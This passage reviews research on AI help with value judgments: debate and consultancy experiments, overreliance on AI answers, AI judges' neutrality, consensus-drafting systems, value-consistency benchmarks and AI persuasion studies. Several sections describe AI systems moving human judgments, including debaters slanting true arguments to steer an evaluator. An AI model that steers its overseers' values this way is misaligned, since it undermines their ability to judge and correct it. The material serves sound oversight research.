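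People seem to vary in how firmly they hold their judgments about moral dilemmas. Order and wording sway enough people to change the averages, including people who have studied the dilemmas professionally, but many may have firm views that no ordering would change. Only testing a particular evaluator can show how firm her views are.

For the hospital decision, such a test would only need to show whether the evaluators' weights favoured the same plan, not find an exact weight. Different evaluators could meet the families and see the figures in different orders, hear different opening questions, and answer again after a month. If all their weights favoured the same plan, it would matter little whether the evaluators had discovered those weights or created them. If the weights favoured different plans, the choice could depend on the order of the visits or on a number in the first question, and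 the hospital would need some other reason to prefer one evaluator's answer to another's.

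## Experiments on AI-assisted judgment of value questions

The people in those experiments reflected alone or with one another. An AI system can do much of the reading and reasoning for people. Researchers can usually find out whether this help improved people's judgments on factual questions, but on value questions they have to measure something else and argue that it is relevant.

### The missing answer key

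Most experiments on oversight have a similar design. Researchers choose questions with known answers and hide those answers from a human judge. The judge answers the questions with and without help, and the researchers count how many more the judge gets right with help.

In Jain and colleagues' study of factual sentences, the AI system was more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. The researchers then tested ten kinds of assistance on people judging such sentences. People relied too much on the system when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them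 less accurate.

Relying on a system too much means accepting its answer when the answer is wrong, so the researchers needed the answer key to detect it. If the same assistant told the hospital evaluator that closeness to family deserves a weight of 1.5 and she agreed, there would be no answer key to show whether she had relied on it too much.

Even when a test has an answer key, people can score well using a poor method. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people scored higher with a chatbot than they did unaided. On the test of factual knowledge, people wrote an average of 4.5 messages to the chatbot before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they wrote none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to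 the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone, but it is hardly oversight, and a person who used it with a much more capable system would accept almost every answer. On a value question, it would lead an evaluator to adopt the assistant's weight for a consideration whenever she had none of her own.

Recchia and colleagues also gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and could check them online, and half also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. An evaluator who becomes more confident in a weight after studying the assistant's case for it may therefore have learned very little about whether to trust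 that weight.

### What researchers measure instead

Without a key, researchers can look for other signs of a good judgment. Each sign can also appear when the judgment is bad.

| Measure | A good result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judgment stays the same when someone rewords the question | A rule that ignores families altogether is perfectly consistent |
| Agreement | Different people or AI systems reach the same judgment | They may share a bias, or have agreed to something vague |
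| Later endorsement | The person still accepts the judgment after time to think | The assistant may have persuaded her very effectively |
| Neutrality | An AI system doesn't take sides where people disagree | This particular person may have a firm view |

A bad result is often easier to interpret than a good one. If an assistant recommends plan B but switches to plan A when someone swaps the columns, its advice is unreliable whatever the right weight is. But an assistant that recommends plan B in either order could still be wrong.

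Measures of consistency and neutrality can also conflict. If Irene gives a weight of 0.5 in one setting and 1.5 in another, an assistant could stay neutral by reporting both and letting her decide, but this wouldn't produce one consistent judgment. Always using 1.5 would, but the assistant would then be taking a side. Which of these counts as success is a normative assumption that a researcher has to make before running the experiment.

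### Debates about contested facts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, using a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The claims were controversial but factual, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less effectively than surgical masks. The set contained no value questions, such as whether a government should make people wear masks.

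In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the human judge could question them. In comparison sessions, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges both became about 7 points more accurate after debate. Mainstream judges finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

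This is good evidence that debate can help people with strong opinions to judge facts. Without an answer key, the researchers would still have known that judges with mainstream views changed their answers in 24.1% of debates and 38.3% of consultancies. But that difference could have arisen because debate made people cling to their opinions, or because the lone consultant talked them out of correct answers.

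The answer key supports the second explanation, because these judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. If the debates had been about how much closeness to family should count, the researchers could have counted how often judges changed their minds, but they could not have checked whether the judges should have done so.

### AI judges where people disagree

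Developers increasingly use AI systems as judges in place of people, including in debates. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested how such judges handle questions that divide people. They collected questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and several other kinds of disagreement. One question asks whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Another asks whether doctors should carry out a procedure that would leave one patient paraplegic but save four others from paraplegia. Where the researchers had data on how people answered, they generally kept only questions on which neither answer got more than 70% of the votes.

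Radharapu and colleagues tested five language models in different roles. As answerers, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they read a short case for each side and either compared them, with ties allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10. In debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers measured neutrality as the percentage of neutral answers, ties or equal scores.

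Models often took sides when judging, even if they were fairly neutral when answering questions themselves. On matters of taste, GPT-4o was neutral 75 percentage points less often when it compared two cases than when it answered for itself, and 34 points less often after a debate. On moral dilemmas, its neutrality fell by 54 points when it compared cases and 53 points after a debate. Debate reduced neutrality on most kinds of question, but Llama 3.1 8B became more neutral about cultural norms, and both Llama models became more neutral about ambiguous language.

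The drop was usually smaller after a debate than when a judge compared two short cases, so much of the problem may come from asking a model to pick a winner at all. Whichever models were debating, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku differed as judges: GPT-4o declared ties 33 to 40% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 8 to 11%. If a developer used AI judges to settle the third weight, the result might depend more on the choice of judge than on what the debaters said.

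Neutral verdicts are also hard to interpret. According to Radharapu and colleagues, the judges paid more attention to the quality of the reasoning and presentation than to the position, and often declared a tie when both sides argued well. Such a tie is better evidence about the essays than about the dilemma. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o tended to choose a side unless the instructions offered a neutral option.

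Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that a model shouldn't always be neutral when people disagree. Suppose the hospital evaluator has a settled weight of 1, so that plan B beats plan A by 25 to 24. If an AI judge declares a tie because people in general disagree about families and hospitals, its verdict reflects public disagreement instead of her judgment. A tie would suit Irene better, but the judge would need information showing that the evaluator was Irene.

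The debaters and judges in this experiment were all models from 2024 or earlier, and later models may behave differently. The experiment shows a risk in replacing human judges with AI ones, but it did not test how people would judge the same debates.

### Statements that a group will endorse

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses two language models to look for agreement among people. Participants write their opinions on a question. One model then drafts statements for the whole group, and the other predicts how strongly participants will endorse each draft. The participants rank the drafts and criticize the top one, and the system revises it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes this as a very controlled kind of deliberation, since participants can't interact directly.

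*Habermolt* (2026) reports that people in a large UK study rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements, and that the system took account of dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority. This result is an achievement, but it measures how well the machine writes statements that people like.

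People can endorse the same statement without agreeing about values. Suppose one member of the hospital's committee gives closeness a weight of 0.5 and another gives it 1.5. Both could sign a statement that the hospital must protect lives while keeping families together wherever possible, but the first would then vote for plan A and the second for plan B. Searching for statements people will endorse somewhat favors wording like this. The round of criticism could help if somebody asked which plan the statement supported.

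*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of what to optimize, the training data and the method of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for, which would mean that the machine's designers make normative assumptions before participants give any opinions.

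*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the original work, considers whether AI mediators could ease the trade-offs between including many people, deliberating seriously and giving everyone an equal say. It limits the mediator's role to bringing viewpoints together and leaves other parts of deliberation to human moderators, separate AI systems or the design of the wider process. A hospital committee therefore could not rely on the mediator alone to check its forecasts or correct its members' misunderstandings.

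Even with a fast mediator, participants have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would save people time, but a representative would have to predict what its person thinks about questions that person may never have considered. Two representatives could agree on a weight of 1 even if the people they represent have no weight in mind.

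Other systems show how people disagree. *Habermolt* describes Pol.is, which uses people's votes to group them by opinion, and work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a population's views proportionally. Two statements explaining why some members favour 0.5 and others 1.5 might be more useful to the committee than one that everybody could sign.

### Criteria that people write and weight themselves

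In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) studied the values behind people's preferences more directly. They recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each person up to 20 requests that a user might send to a chatbot. For each request, participants ranked four possible replies, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a reply should definitely avoid this) to 10 (it should definitely do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. The cleaned dataset has 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

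One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The criteria with positive average ratings included citing real trials, giving arguments for and against, and taking a clear, one-sided stance, even though the last two conflict. Another request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One of its criteria was that the chatbot should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context.

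The researchers score a reply by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average has a weight of 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. One that only its author rated, at 10, has a weight of 10. The researchers then divide the total by the highest possible score. The result is a weighted sum like the hospital evaluator's, except that a crowd supplied the weights. In a shorter version of the data, the researchers keep up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict and weight them equally.

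The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted people's choices among new replies. For 140 of the requests, a language model rewrote the crowd's top-ranked reply in two ways, once to satisfy more of the criteria and once just to be clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, ranked the three versions. When two replies had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, presumably because averaging hides much of the disagreement between individuals.

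So the criteria carry information about what people prefer, including people who had no part in writing them. But the scores use the crowd's average ratings, so the test doesn't show whether one person's own weights predict her own choices, which the hospital evaluator would need to know. An average weight of 1 might describe a crowd in which half say 0.5 and half say 1.5.

People also rated the criteria after ranking the replies. Some may have been justifying a choice they had already made, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have influenced participants. Success at predicting later choices suggests that the criteria were more than after-the-fact justifications. It doesn't show that people held them beforehand, because someone who makes up a criterion today may sincerely apply it next week. Similarly, shoppers who start from an arbitrary price go on to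 give prices consistent with it.

Hitzig and colleagues note that when people's preferences are split, there may be "no single stable target to predict". The same could be true of Irene alone. Their shorter version uses a language model to help remove conflicts between criteria, and it often reflects the group's dominant views. A similar summary of Irene's answers might keep the weight she gave more often and drop the other as noise.

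This method's clearest benefit is that people can see the weights and object to them. One criterion for replying to a parent who wants to talk to a child about being gay is that the chatbot should encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks this isn't the chatbot's business can remove the criterion and check whether the ranking of replies changes. A hospital evaluator could do the same with the weight for closeness and learn how much the decision depended on it, even if she still didn't know what the weight should be.

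### Consistent answers from AI systems

A developer might check whether an AI system's answers are consistent before asking it for advice about values. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests this with 114,745 pairs of prompts about controversies described on Wikipedia. In one pair, the first prompt asks the system to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and the second asks why it believes they are necessary and even beneficial. A system with a stable view should reject the premise of at least one prompt, and a system that stays neutral on both also counts as consistent.

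Another language model rates how far the two replies agree, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. A pair gets a 2 if the system refuses both prompts and a 0 if it refuses only one. The system's score is the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Consistency score | Refused both prompts | Refused one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 15.1% | 30.4% |
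| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.9 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 chat | 19.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air base | 7.4 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The last model had learned to predict text but had no further training in how to behave. Letting models reason at length before replying raised Qwen3-235B's score from 42.9 to 57.4 but left Claude Sonnet 4's at about 68.

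The scale is only approximate. When the researchers created pairs of replies that fully agreed, the rating model gave them an average of 81.5, while human annotators gave a sample of these pairs 99. A score near 70 is therefore closer to full agreement than it looks.

A high score is still weak evidence of whose values the system holds. Under the scoring rule, a system that refused every prompt should score 100, and so should one that firmly opposed the evaluator on every issue. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model could score high while prioritizing values many people consider undesirable. If an assistant gave closeness a weight of 0 however anyone phrased the question, it would choose plan A every time. If the evaluator's unstated weight were 1, the assistant would be consistently wrong about what she valued.

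Low scores can be misleading too. The prompts ask a system to explain why it believes something, and some systems may treat this as an instruction to argue for it, which a debater in an oversight scheme has to be able to do for whichever side it is given. The inconsistency is more worrying if an evaluator takes the reply as advice, because she might get support for plan A or plan B depending on how she phrased her question.

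Other tests check other kinds of consistency. Moore, Deshpande and Yang, in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. *VALCON* (2026) puts a model in two roles for each value principle. A system is less likely to pass these tests by luck, but it could pass all of them with values that the evaluator rejects.

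In *EigenBench*, a group of models judge one another's replies by a written constitution that describes a set of values, and a formula combines their judgments into a weighted consensus. An evaluator could use this to find the model that, according to other models, best follows a constitution she has written. But if her constitution mentioned lives and waiting times and left out families, the models might all agree on how to fill that gap without their answer being her own judgment.

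### Help that moves the judgment

An assistant can also change the judgment it is meant to help with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and immediately rated it again.

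The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. In a later experiment on behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

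The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. The debaters averaged 54 words per message, while the AI systems averaged 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against the AI that had beaten them. These debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so limiting an assistant to human length and speed would reduce its influence but not remove it.

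Some of this movement may have been an improvement. Opinions about policy mix facts with values, and a person who learns something relevant has a good reason to change her mind. But each persuader was trying to move people towards a set position and presumably chose information to do that. The ratings can't show how much of the change came from correcting beliefs and how much from changing what people cared about, and even a selection of entirely true statements could have done both.

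Honest debate doesn't remove this problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can still choose among winning arguments. In the paper's model, a debater can also slant its statements slightly without affecting its chance of winning. The paper proposes having the opposing debater look for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which reduces such influence but gives the judge more work.

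In the hospital case, two debaters might argue about whether plan B would score only 6 points for lives saved. The honest debater could win with accurate forecasts while drawing every example from patients who died without their families. The evaluator would then have the right score for lives saved, but she might give closeness a weight of 1.5 when other true examples would have led her to give it 0.5.

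One way to look for such an influence would be to ask her again later. The 685 people who returned for the CoVal study ranked new replies, so they didn't reconsider an earlier judgment that an AI system had helped them make. Researchers may have run a study in 2026 that asked people to reconsider such judgments, but this has not been checked.

Such a study could compare evaluators whose assistants had emphasized different facts. Suppose that after a month, those who had heard mostly about families still answered 1.5 and those who had heard mostly about mortality still answered 0.5. Each evaluator might sincerely endorse her own answer, but the hospital couldn't determine from her endorsement which assistant to use.
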